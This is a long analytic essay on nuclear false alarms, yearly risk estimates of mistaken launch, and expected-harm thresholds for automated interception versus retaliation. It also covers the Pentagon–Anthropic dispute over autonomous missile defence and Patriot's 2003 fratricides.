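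A second sensor could have made this alarm more convincing, because the rocket was real and an infrared satellite with a view of it would have confirmed a launch. The satellite would have helped only if it had also shown that the rocket took off from land. Dual phenomenology protects against a sensor or computer that reports a nonexistent missile, but much less against people misreading a real rocket.

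The other two threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980 show the same difference. In October 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported a submarine missile launched off Oregon. A satellite would have detected no launch plume. Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got the call at four in the morning and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading towards the United States. Those missiles were real, so a second type of sensor would have confirmed them. Officers instead needed to track them for longer.

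### Turning alarms into a yearly risk

Nobody has launched nuclear missiles by mistake, so the rate can't be measured directly. Engineers have the same problem with nuclear power stations. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, describes their solution, which is to estimate the steps that lead to a disaster and combine them. In its simplest form, the calculation for a mistaken launch is:

mistaken launches per year = serious false alarms per year × chance of launching on each one

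The early models dealt mainly with time. Barbara Marsh's 1985 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School and *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) treated false alarms as random events that arrive at a steady average rate. Both compared how long officers take to resolve an alarm with how long leaders have to decide. An alarm is most dangerous if it is still unresolved when that time runs out.

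Barrett and colleagues adapt this part of the older models. They assume that most alarms are resolved quickly and a few drag on, so that:

share of alarms still unresolved = e^(−decision time ÷ average time to resolve an alarm)

Their most likely value for the average time is 3.5 minutes. The table applies this value to one country in a 30-day crisis, with display conferences occurring at their average rate for 1977 to 1983, or about 12 alarms over the 30 days.

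| Minutes to decide | Alarms still unresolved | Chance of at least one in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 94% |
| 10 | 6% | 49% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4% |

The middle row uses the same ten minutes as the invented case, and its result is close to the one Wallace and colleagues published. They concluded that if a country planned to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would have about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. The chance of a resulting war would be lower, because leaders might still refuse to launch. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such crises happen.

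The result depends heavily on the assumption about how long alarms last, which Barrett and colleagues say needs checking against data. If a few alarms last much longer than the formula predicts, 20 minutes is less safe than the result suggests.

Barrett and colleagues then estimated the yearly chance of a mistaken launch for the United States and Russia together. Their average estimate is 2%, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the average comes from calm periods. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%.

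They assume that the chance of a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis starting in any year is most likely 2%, and that such a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They also assume that alarm rates have not changed since 1983 and that the Russian system works much like the American one. They think their crisis estimate is probably too high, but that the model leaves out many ways for things to go wrong.

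The chance that a leader would launch is the least reliable estimate, because there is almost no evidence about it and the figures mostly reflect that lack of data. Barrett and colleagues use a standard formula in which, if something could have happened n times and never did, the average estimate of its chance next time is 1/(n + 2). They had one case from calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, which gives a one in three chance of launch, and none from crises, which gives one in two.

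A simplified version of the calm-period estimate assumes that two countries each hold threat assessment conferences at the American rate, for a total of about 1.7 a year, or 63 over the 37 years that the model covers. If none of the 63 had reached the top level, the formula gives a 1 in 65 chance that the next one will. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and then by 1/3 gives about 0.9% a year, close to the full model's figure for calm periods. But this version uses the Norwegian rocket as evidence about leaders without counting it among the alarms that reached the top level. Counting it there too would double the result.

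Other estimates are similar. Hellman's earlier work put the risk of nuclear war between the two countries, from all causes, at around 1% a year. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, calculated that the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years, including wars that began with a crisis or conventional fighting, was more than 50%, which is roughly what a constant risk of about 1% a year would produce. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these estimates draw on the same few Cold War events, and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, considers the existing estimates "all of questionable validity" because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. Governments may have nothing better, since RAND found in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method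 for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### What an automatic responder changes

An AI system could reduce the number of serious false alarms by recognising a falling rocket body or a chip fault sooner than people do, and it could also resolve alarms faster. In the formula above, halving the average time to resolve an alarm has the same effect as doubling the time to decide. For a leader with ten minutes, halving it would cut the chance of an unresolved alarm during the crisis from 49% to 4%. The AI system would not need any authority to respond to provide this benefit.

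In every case described here, people received a false report of attack and didn't launch. If the AI can also launch without human approval, every false alarm that crosses its threshold leads to a launch, so its rate of mistaken launches equals the rate of those alarms.

Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert bomber crews on any indication of a missile attack, so a bad chip sent them to their aircraft twice in four days. The false alarms did little harm because crews can switch engines off. SAC then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

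Suppose people would launch on one in 1,000 of the alarms that lead to a threat assessment conference. At six such alarms in seven years, the United States would launch by mistake about once in 1,200 years. To be safer than those people, an AI that replaced them would have to cross its threshold falsely less often than that. To be 95% confident that it did, testers would have to run it for about 3,500 years without a false crossing.

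If people are much less reliable and would launch on, say, one false alarm in ten, the AI would do better than them if it falsely crossed its threshold less than once in about 12 years. Showing this would take 35 years without a false crossing. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between calm periods and crises.

Simulations could replace some of the years of testing, but only for faults that somebody thought to include. NORAD's engineers didn't foresee that their test data would appear on the live display, or that a line check would turn into an attack report.

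The formula also assumes that alarms are independent, and automatic responses could make that assumption much less accurate. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how one side might raise its readiness after a false alarm, the other side might detect this and respond, and that response might seem to confirm the original alarm. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction in 1980, an unnamed US defence official would not assure them that it couldn't happen. People can pause while the data are checked, but if both sides had automated their responses, the loop could run faster than anyone could check the first alarm.

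### What decades without a launch can prove

Decades have passed without a mistaken launch, which rules out the highest of these estimates. Hellman (2020) considers a 10% yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war almost surely too high. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch is enough to reject, with 95% confidence, an average risk above 8% a year. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6%.

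We can't tell smaller risks apart using this record. If the risk were 2% a year, there would still be a 36% chance of getting through the 51 years from 1975 to 2026 without a mistaken launch. Even a risk of 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of at least one mistaken launch over a century.

The objection is stronger when it is based on the individual alarms. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, and none did. If each had been a fair test, the chance of war per incident would probably be below 5%. But experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war, and many may have been easy tests. Political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

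Brown drew a reassuring conclusion from the same alarms, telling Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. If he was right, the long record without a launch is mainly evidence about people and procedures, and it provides little evidence about a system that would launch without them.

Developers could try to build a track record for such a system by replaying the old alarms, if the data survive. If it refused to launch in all six alarms that led to threat assessment conferences between 1977 and 1983, testers could be 95% confident only that it would launch on fewer than 39% of such alarms. If it also refused to launch in all 999 display conferences, that limit would fall to about 0.3% per alarm. At the average rate of 143 alarms a year, this would still allow a mistaken launch every two or three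 years.

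## How sure the system must be before acting

A system that can respond without a person's approval needs a rule for turning a probability into a decision. The simplest rule gives each response an action threshold, which is the probability of attack above which responding is better than waiting. The threshold depends on two quantities:

- F is the harm that the response causes if the alarm is false.
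- B is the harm that responding now averts if the attack is real.

B is a net figure. It excludes deaths that the response can't prevent, and any harm that the response causes during a real attack counts against it.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an attack is under way. A response then averts harm B with probability p and causes harm F with probability 1 − p, so it reduces harm on average only if:

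p × B > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > F ÷ (F + B)

In odds, the rule is to respond only if the odds of attack are greater than F ÷ B.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of how much the threshold can vary. Doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic.

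Earthquake alerts are closer to missile warning, because the shaking arrives too soon for anyone to approve them. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagine a printing company whose presses would jam in a strong earthquake, causing $1,000 of damage. Shutting the presses down in time prevents the damage but costs $200. A false alarm therefore costs the company $200, and a correct alert saves it $800. The company should shut down the presses if the probability of strong shaking is above 20%.

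Minson and colleagues also simulated 10 million earthquakes. For a user whose possible damage was 100 times the cost of acting, responding once the probability reached 5% cut total costs by 80%, although 79% of the alerts were false. Waiting until it reached 50% cut costs by only 28%, because the user missed most of the damaging earthquakes. Minson and colleagues think automatic alerts are poorly suited to nuclear power stations, because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

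If B is zero, the threshold is 100%, which no uncertain report can exceed. If B is negative, responding makes even a real attack worse, so no probability is high enough to justify it. Software would have to check for this case separately. For example, with F at 200 and B at −300, the formula gives a threshold of −2, and a program that only compared p with the threshold would always respond.

### What 90% justifies in the invented case

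Suppose a mistaken nuclear launch starts a war that kills 200 million people, while launching before impact in a real attack saves 2 million, perhaps by destroying weapons the attacker hasn't fired yet. (The real gain may be smaller, or nothing.) Launching then reduces expected deaths only if the probability that the attack is real is above 200 ÷ 202, or about 99%. At 90%, launching would cause an expected 20 million deaths and prevent 1.8 million.

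For interception, suppose that firing at a missile that isn't there causes one death on average, and that firing at a real one prevents 1,000 deaths. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. So the same 90% report justifies firing interceptors but not launching nuclear missiles.

Only the ratio of F to B matters, so nobody has to know either number exactly:

| F ÷ B | Threshold | Is 90% enough? |
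|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (interception) | 0.1% | Yes |
| 1/10 | 9% | Yes |
| 1 | 50% | Yes |
| 9 | 90% | Break-even |
| 10 | 91% | No |
| 100 (retaliation) | 99% | No |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | No |

Retaliating at 90% confidence would make sense only if an early launch saved more than about 22 million people. Even if F, the number of people killed by a mistaken launch, were 20 million instead of 200 million, the threshold would be 91%, and the report would still fall short.

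The interception result is uncertain because F includes any chance that the response starts a war. If firing interceptors on a false alarm had more than a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing the same 200 million deaths, F would exceed 9,000, and 90% would no longer be enough. But stopping a nuclear warhead aimed at a city would save far more than 1,000 people, and a larger B would restore the case for firing. Raising the alarm can also increase the risk of war. Waking leaders harms almost nobody, but sending bombers into the air could lead the other side to consider launching its own missiles.

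Calibration matters much more for retaliation than for interception. If the AI reports a 90% chance of a real attack and the true figure is 40%, firing interceptors is still right. But if it reports 99.5% and the true figure is 98%, retaliating is a mistake. To be 95% confident that reports above the retaliation threshold are right at least 99% of the time, testers would need about 300 such reports in a row without an error.

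Designers also have to define the attack and its consequences separately, or they may count the same thing twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues demonstrate this error with a trial of a blood thinner for people who have already had a clot. If analysts count a new clot as both the disease and the harm from the disease, the formula gives a treatment threshold of 83%. The correct threshold is a 5.9% risk of another clot. A similar error could occur if an AI reported the probability of a large attack but its designers had already reduced B to allow for small ones.

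### How strong the evidence has to be

The threshold also determines how strong a warning must be. By Bayes' rule, the warning's likelihood ratio must exceed F ÷ B divided by the prior odds of attack. For retaliation, the ratio must exceed about 100 million with the earlier peacetime prior of 1 in 1 million, or about 100,000 with the crisis prior of 1 in 1,000.

Alarms from the two sensors with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared fault multiply the odds of an attack by only about 9,700. They could justify a launch only if the probability of attack was already above 1% before either alarm, ten times the 0.1% assumed for a crisis.

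In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe of the US National Defense University tried to apply this test using data on wars since 1816. They estimated an 8.8% chance each year of an attack on NATO and fitted a curve to the number of deaths. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launching on warning if the retaliation could be on any scale.

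Their answer changes if the warning system can determine the attack's maximum size. If satellites confirm that only ten missiles are coming and each can kill at most a million people, they consider it rational to respond at a likelihood ratio of about 6.

That figure is far too low for a nuclear launch. In their own formula, a ratio of 6 is enough only if a mistaken response kills fewer than roughly 80,000 people. They also use the probability of an attack in a whole year as the prior, while their example of a radar false-alarm rate, 0.1%, appears to apply to single detections. If the 8.8% probability is spread evenly over the year, the chance of an attack in any ten minutes is less than two in a million, which would make the required ratio more than 50,000 times higher. Their argument works better for bombers, which commanders can recall.

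### Why a significance level is not a threshold

A statistical significance level is the probability of getting a signal of at least a given strength when there is no attack. A sensor that raises an alarm on 0.1% of occasions without an attack has a significance level of 0.001. With the peacetime prior, an alarm from that sensor means the probability of an attack is only about 0.1%. Someone could easily misread the significance level as 99.9% certainty of an attack, which would clear the retaliation threshold.

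A significance level doesn't account for F, B or how likely an attack was beforehand. A much stricter level doesn't solve this. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at "five sigma", a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. A missile alarm that strong would raise the peacetime probability of attack to about 78%, well short of 99%. Reaching 99% would take a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100 million. If each occasion lasts ten minutes, that is one false alarm in about 1,900 years.

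A fixed level that suits a response at one prior can be wrong at another. In the example, a level of 0.001 is about right for the interceptors in peacetime but would be too strict for them in a crisis. For retaliation, it would be far too lax in either setting.

Significance levels are still useful for specifying sensors. Engineers can measure a false-alarm rate without data from a real attack or an agreed prior, so a buyer can write a maximum rate into a contract. The contract should say "false alarm" instead of "Type I" or "Type II" error, because two engineers could read a limit on Type I errors in opposite ways. Most statisticians would call a false alarm a Type I error, but Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck's *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* uses that name for a missed signal.

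### Waiting for another reading

So far, this section has compared responding now with never responding. Often the system could also wait a minute or two for better data before deciding. Doctors have the same choice when they can order another test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the single threshold into two to allow for testing. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor rules the disease out without testing. Above the upper threshold, the doctor treats at once, and between the two, the test is worth doing.

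Suppose a radar will report in two minutes. It detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions without one, and its errors are independent of whatever produced the 90%. Suppose also that waiting reduces B by 5%. Comparing an immediate response with a response that depends on the radar gives these ranges:

| Response | Don't respond, even if the radar confirms | Wait for the radar | Respond at once |
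|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | Below 0.0001% | 0.0001% to 1.7% | Above 1.7% |
| Retaliation | Below 10% | 10% to 99.94% | Above 99.94% |

If the probability of attack is 90%, the system should fire interceptors immediately. Even if the radar then detected nothing, the probability would still be about 8%, far above the 0.1% threshold. The radar report can't change the decision, so there is no reason to wait for it.

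For retaliation, the radar report could change the decision. Compared with never launching, launching immediately would cause about 18 million more expected deaths, while waiting and launching only if the radar confirms the attack would cause about 1.7 million fewer.

Being able to wait for more data raises the threshold for an immediate launch from 99% to 99.94%. As time runs out, the threshold falls back to 99%, but no lower. Suppose the system has a 90% report, and the radar report would arrive after the last moment for launching from the silos. Waiting would give up the 1.8 million lives that an early launch is expected to save, but it would avoid the 20 million deaths expected from a mistaken one. A deadline can therefore remove the reason to wait for more data, but it can't justify launching on a 90% report.

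Sometimes a system has no time for a second reading. In their model of accidental war, Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's most likely decision time after detecting a submarine-launched missile was effectively zero. A system in that position has to act on the first report or give up the option of launching on warning.

If readings keep arriving, the system can repeat the comparison after each one, as the analyst does in Blum and Paté-Cornell's model. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratios as the data come in, and stops when the product passes an upper or lower limit. With a deadline, the two limits move closer together and meet at the last moment when a response is possible. But multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence from repeated sweeps by the same radar,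 because one fault could affect them all.

A change in the US Navy's launch procedures fits this reasoning. *MAD FICTION* (Blair, 2014) reports that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found a weakness that could have let hackers take over a radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected order. Submarines at sea can wait for confirmation with little risk, but the Air Force did not make the same change for its land-based missiles because a delay during a surprise attack might mean losing them.

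Raising the alarm early also makes waiting more useful, because leaders who are still asleep when the radar data arrive can't choose a response. In the invented case, the AI should therefore raise the alarm at once and fire interceptors if it has a target within range. It should not launch nuclear missiles before a second sensor has reported.

### Whose deaths count

The retaliation example makes a moral assumption, because F includes deaths in both countries after a mistaken launch, but B excludes the people the launch would kill in the attacking country if the attack were real. Suppose the 200 million deaths were split evenly between the two countries, and that retaliating against a real attack would kill 100 million people in the attacking country.

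| Deaths that count | F (millions) | B (millions) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries if the alarm is false, own country if the attack is real | 200 | 2 | 99% |
| Own country only | 100 | 2 | 98% |
| Everyone in both cases | 200 | −98 | None |

A leader who cared only about their own citizens would still need to be 98% certain that the warning was real before launching, because a mistaken launch would provoke retaliation against those citizens. With the same numbers, a leader who valued everyone's lives equally would never launch.

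Defenders of retaliation can reply that the table omits deterrence, since a credible threat to retaliate may prevent the attack. That benefit comes from what the adversary expects before any alarm. It can justify making the threat, but the threat has already failed once missiles are on their way.

In medicine, too, people's values can change the threshold a lot. In the studies that Djulbegovic and colleagues cite, some patients considered a clot 22 times as bad as a serious bleed, while others considered them equally bad. Treatment makes sense for the first group once the risk of another clot reaches 0.3%, and for the second once it reaches 5.9%.

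### Whether such harms can be weighed at all

Some people believe that killing civilians on a huge scale is wrong whatever the numbers. On that view, a country should never retaliate against cities, so it needs no formula for deciding when to do so.

Anyone who would accept retaliation at some level of certainty is already weighing the harms, even without using numbers. An officer who would launch at 90% but not at 80% is treating a mistaken launch (F) as between four and nine times as bad as losing the benefit of an early one (B). Writing the ratio down lets other people dispute it. It also separates estimating p, the probability that the attack is real, from setting F and B. An AI may be able to estimate p from sensor data, but F and B depend on judgements about war and the value of lives, which political leaders would have to make in advance.

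A programmed threshold applies to every alarm for as long as the system is running, and during the Cold War American officers assessed more than a hundred possible threats in an average year. This weakens another objection, that averages make sense for earthquakes, which recur, but not for a decision that a country might face once. The objection would be more persuasive if a leader were making a single choice with no rule.

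Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that doctors often depart from expected-value reasoning, and that some evidence fits a model based on regret better. They doubt that any one theory of rationality suits every situation. But the alternatives also have problems when applied to nuclear warning.

### Worst-case reasoning

One alternative, which could seem prudent when nobody trusts the probabilities, is to ignore them and choose the response with the least bad worst outcome. Here, either mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose a real attack would kill 100 million people if the country waited and 98 million if it launched early, while launching on a false alarm would start a war that killed 200 million. The worst outcome is then 200 million deaths from launching and 100 million from waiting, so the rule favours waiting even if the attack is 99.9999% certain.

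Now suppose a real attack would kill 300 million people, or 298 million with an early launch. The worst outcome is 300 million deaths if the country waits and 298 million if it launches, so the rule favours launching even if the probability of attack is one in a billion. An early launch still saves only 2 million people if the attack is real and kills 200 million if it is not. The result has changed because of deaths that would occur whether or not the country launched early.

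A rule that minimises the greatest possible regret avoids this problem because it compares F directly with B. It favours waiting in both examples. But it still ignores the probability, so it would never allow a response with a large F, however strong the evidence.

A more useful form of caution is to estimate a range of probabilities and launch only if the lowest credible figure exceeds the threshold. In an earlier example, uncertainty about a shared fault left the probability of attack between 1% and 33%. The whole range is below the retaliation threshold and above the interception threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect either decision.

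### Gaming a fixed threshold

An adversary who knows the threshold might design an attack that stays just below it, or a third country might try to push the estimate above it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) analyses a related problem with cyberattacks in mind. In its model, a defender receives an imperfect signal of whether an attack has happened and who was responsible, and potential attackers adapt to the defender's rule for retaliating.

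In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers who can disguise themselves tend to imitate a country that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. Baliga and colleagues mention the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which American officials say Russian military intelligence carried out through North Korean internet addresses. A land-based missile is harder to disguise because its track leads back to the launch site, but it may be unclear who fired a missile from a submarine.

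Retaliation requires a high probability that a particular country attacked, which can be lower than the probability of an attack. If the AI is 90% sure that missiles are coming and, assuming they are, 90% sure which country sent them, it is only 81% sure that that country attacked. Interception doesn't require knowing who sent the missiles.

Raising the threshold doesn't always fully protect against manipulation. Baliga and colleagues find that seeking too much certainty can weaken deterrence. If a signal is already strong enough to trigger retaliation, further checks can only give the defender reasons to hold back, which attackers may exploit.

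Committing to a rule in advance improves deterrence in their model, but under the best rule the defender doesn't retaliate more after every signal. As attackers become more cautious, a larger share of the remaining alarms are false, so the defender may need to retaliate less after weak signals. The model fits nuclear war imperfectly, because mistaken retaliation in it harms only the defender and the wrongly accused party, and the game ends after one round of retaliation.

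Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to exploit, but then it couldn't deter anyone. Low thresholds are safest for responses that do little damage when somebody triggers them on purpose.

A country's own military can also shift the threshold by changing how large B appears. In *MAD FICTION*, Blair argues that Strategic Air Command's planners assigned critical Soviet targets to land-based missiles that had to launch on warning to survive. This made an early launch look indispensable to the war plan. General Butler said the planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". If an AI's designers measured B by targets destroyed instead of lives saved, they would build the same bias into its threshold.

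### "Unambiguous" and "assured" warning

The US military already tolerates different amounts of error for different purposes. According to Hayes, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction requires strategic warning, which covers attacks on the United States, to be "unambiguous" as well as timely and accurate. For theatre warning, which covers regional attacks with shorter-range missiles, commanders have adopted a policy called "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". When officers confirm a theatre launch by voice, they also describe a worst case.

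This difference is in the direction the formula implies. A theatre warning mostly prompts troops to take cover or ready their defences, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The missiles may arrive within minutes, so waiting for confirmation could leave no time to take cover.

The strategic standard is harder to defend, because one word covers decisions that require very different levels of certainty. STRATCOM's purposes for strategic warning include "force survival", which covers getting bombers off the ground, and "force employment", which covers launching missiles. The bombers would have to take off before a warning was certain enough to justify a launch, so a single standard would not suit both decisions.

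An engineer who had to program "unambiguous" into an AI would also have to choose a probability for it. The engineer could choose 95% or 99.99%, and that choice would decide whether a report with 99% confidence led to a launch. Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded and calls the assumption that it is unambiguous "often misleading if not delusional".

The theatre and strategic systems share satellites and ground stations, so a report that met only the looser standard could influence a decision that needs the stricter one. An officer or an AI receiving the report would need to know which standard it had met. Hayes worries that regional events could escalate within seconds or minutes because the warning system is now global and centralised.

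### NORAD's two-of-three rule

Under the rule Blair described, NORAD needed positive signs from two of its three sources, and strategic intelligence already counted as one of the two in a crisis.

Given the numbers used so far, it was reasonable to give the crisis and a sensor alarm equal weight, because raising the prior from one in a million to one in 1,000 changes the odds about as much as an alarm from one sensor. Alarms from two sensors in peacetime, or from one sensor in a crisis, give a probability of about 50%. That is more than enough to wake the president or fire interceptors, but far below the 99% needed to retaliate. A crisis and two alarms together would give 99.9%, or 91% if the sensors had the 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared fault.

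However, Barrett and colleagues also describe a stricter practice for normal times, when NORAD reported high confidence only if more than one radar system confirmed the satellite's detection. If the three sensors were independent, that would have required a probability of about 99.9% even in peacetime. To keep the same standard in a crisis, NORAD could have dropped one of the three confirmations. If it dropped two, as Blair's account implies, the probability behind a "high confidence" report fell from 99.9% to about 50%, which the higher prior doesn't justify.

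According to Barrett and colleagues, Russia's procedures also became less dependent on satellites in a crisis, and could send a missile attack signal on radar data alone. The radars might then have to meet stricter criteria and track the target for longer, which would partly make up for the missing satellite data but take more time.

Agreement between sensors shows only that the missiles are real, not that they carry nuclear warheads. RAND points out that an American conventional weapon using a converted intercontinental missile could look like a nuclear launch to both satellites and radars. This mistake is more likely in a crisis, when the chance of conventional strikes is higher.

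NORAD's practice of counting a lost sensor as a positive sign during a crisis is harder to justify. By the earlier figures, an outage is at most about a tenth as strong as an alarm as evidence of an attack, yet tension plus an outage would count as two of the three signs. An outage alone could justify retaliation only if an attack was already about as likely as not.

Even if officers knew an enemy had destroyed the sensor, that could be weak evidence of a nuclear attack. The upgraded American radars in Greenland, California and England also guide missile defences, so an enemy might attack one to help its conventional missiles get through.

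A president who raises an estimate that already includes the crisis counts the same tension twice. An AI's operators would make the same mistake if they lowered the threshold because of a crisis that had already raised the AI's estimate. A crisis can justify a different threshold only if it changes F or B. It might well increase F, because an adversary already on alert would be more likely to respond to a mistaken launch.

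The intelligence may not be independent of the alarm either. If the other side raises its readiness in reaction to the American response to a false alarm, that could count as confirmation of the alarm under the two-of-three rule.

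## Automatic interception of an incoming missile

The case for automating interception is stronger than the case for automating retaliation, because firing at a missile that isn't there seems to do little harm. In the earlier example, firing interceptors made sense at any probability of attack above 0.1%. That figure assumed that a mistaken shot kills one person on average, and air defences have hit the wrong target often enough that we can check this assumption against real cases.

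### The case for removing the operator

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued for automatic defence on a podcast in March 2026. He was discussing Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence programme, which would put weapons in space. According to The Republic, Michael imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, which flies at over five times the speed of sound. He said a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what to shoot at. He considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, where "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

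The Cipher Brief reports that Michael told senators a space-based interceptor might hit a missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it separates into decoys and several warheads. In Blair's timeline, satellites detect a launch after about a minute. That would leave about 30 seconds for both the decision to fire and the interceptor's flight, which is too short for anyone to approve the shot.

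Large attacks are another reason to automate, because operators can't study dozens of objects individually if they all arrive within minutes. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish decoys from warheads and choose which weapon to use. Identifying decoys would matter mostly later in the flight, after they have separated.

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, matched the amount of automation to the time a threat allows. People made the decisions in its low-stress scenario, AI assisted them in the moderate ones, and the high-stress scenario was fully automated. This is a sensible way to find where people are too slow, but time can't be the only test of how much to automate, because a mistaken shot is just as harmful when the deadline is short.

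The argument that mistaken interceptions do relatively little harm predates Golden Dome. Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) estimated that failing to fire at an Iraqi missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If the death tolls are 1,000 and ten, firing is justified when the probability that the target is a missile exceeds about 1%.

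### The dispute over Claude

Michael's scenario had already become part of a dispute about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that in early December Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

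A Washington Post story, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, gave a slightly different version. In it, a defence official said the conversation took place in January and was about an intercontinental ballistic missile. The official summarised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out".

Anthropic called this account "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that "every iteration of our proposed contract language" would have let its models support missile defence. Amodei repeated to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

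Nobody has published a recording, so outsiders can't tell what Amodei said in the first conversation. But Michael's own account supports Anthropic on the contract terms. He said on the podcast that the company offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for drone swarms. He objected to working by exceptions because he couldn't predict everything the military might need AI for over the next 20 years. The two sides seem to have disagreed more about who should set the limits than about shooting down missiles.

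A 90-second window is too short for a telephone call to be useful, so any permission for automatic fire has to exist before the launch, whether it comes from a contract, a general or code.

Anthropic said that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, called the company's limits reasonable and said language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*, also noted that officials hadn't explained in detail how they wanted to use the technology. The intended use matters because a model that summarises radar data for an operator is much less dangerous than one that selects the target. The Republic reports that by the time of Michael's podcast, Trump had ordered federal agencies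 to stop using Claude, the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company had vowed to sue. These accounts give no evidence about how often an AI would select the wrong target, but older systems provide some.

### How Patriot automates a shot

Patriot is an American air-defence system in service since the early 1980s. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies each one by how it flies, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer.

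John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the 1970s, describes the system's two modes in a 2017 essay for the Washington think tank CNAS. In semi-automatic mode, a person gives the order to fire (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop").

The Army added automation to Patriot gradually as the threats became more complex. Hawley (2007) argues in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crews' job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but that their training and procedures didn't change to match.

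### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. The board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew could check for an IFF reply, but the aircraft's IFF had failed. A simpler code that all coalition aircraft used might still have identified it, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery. Energy Daily reports that the RAF's inquiry also blamed generic classification criteria, which didn't reflect that Iraqi aircraft weren't flying and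 so were unlikely to be firing such missiles. The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. It concluded that if they had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second was a US Navy F/A-18, which the software classified as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't say how long that crew had, and warns that there is often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong. The MIT slides give flight times of three to seven minutes for Iraq's missiles, so a real one would have allowed the crew only a few minutes.

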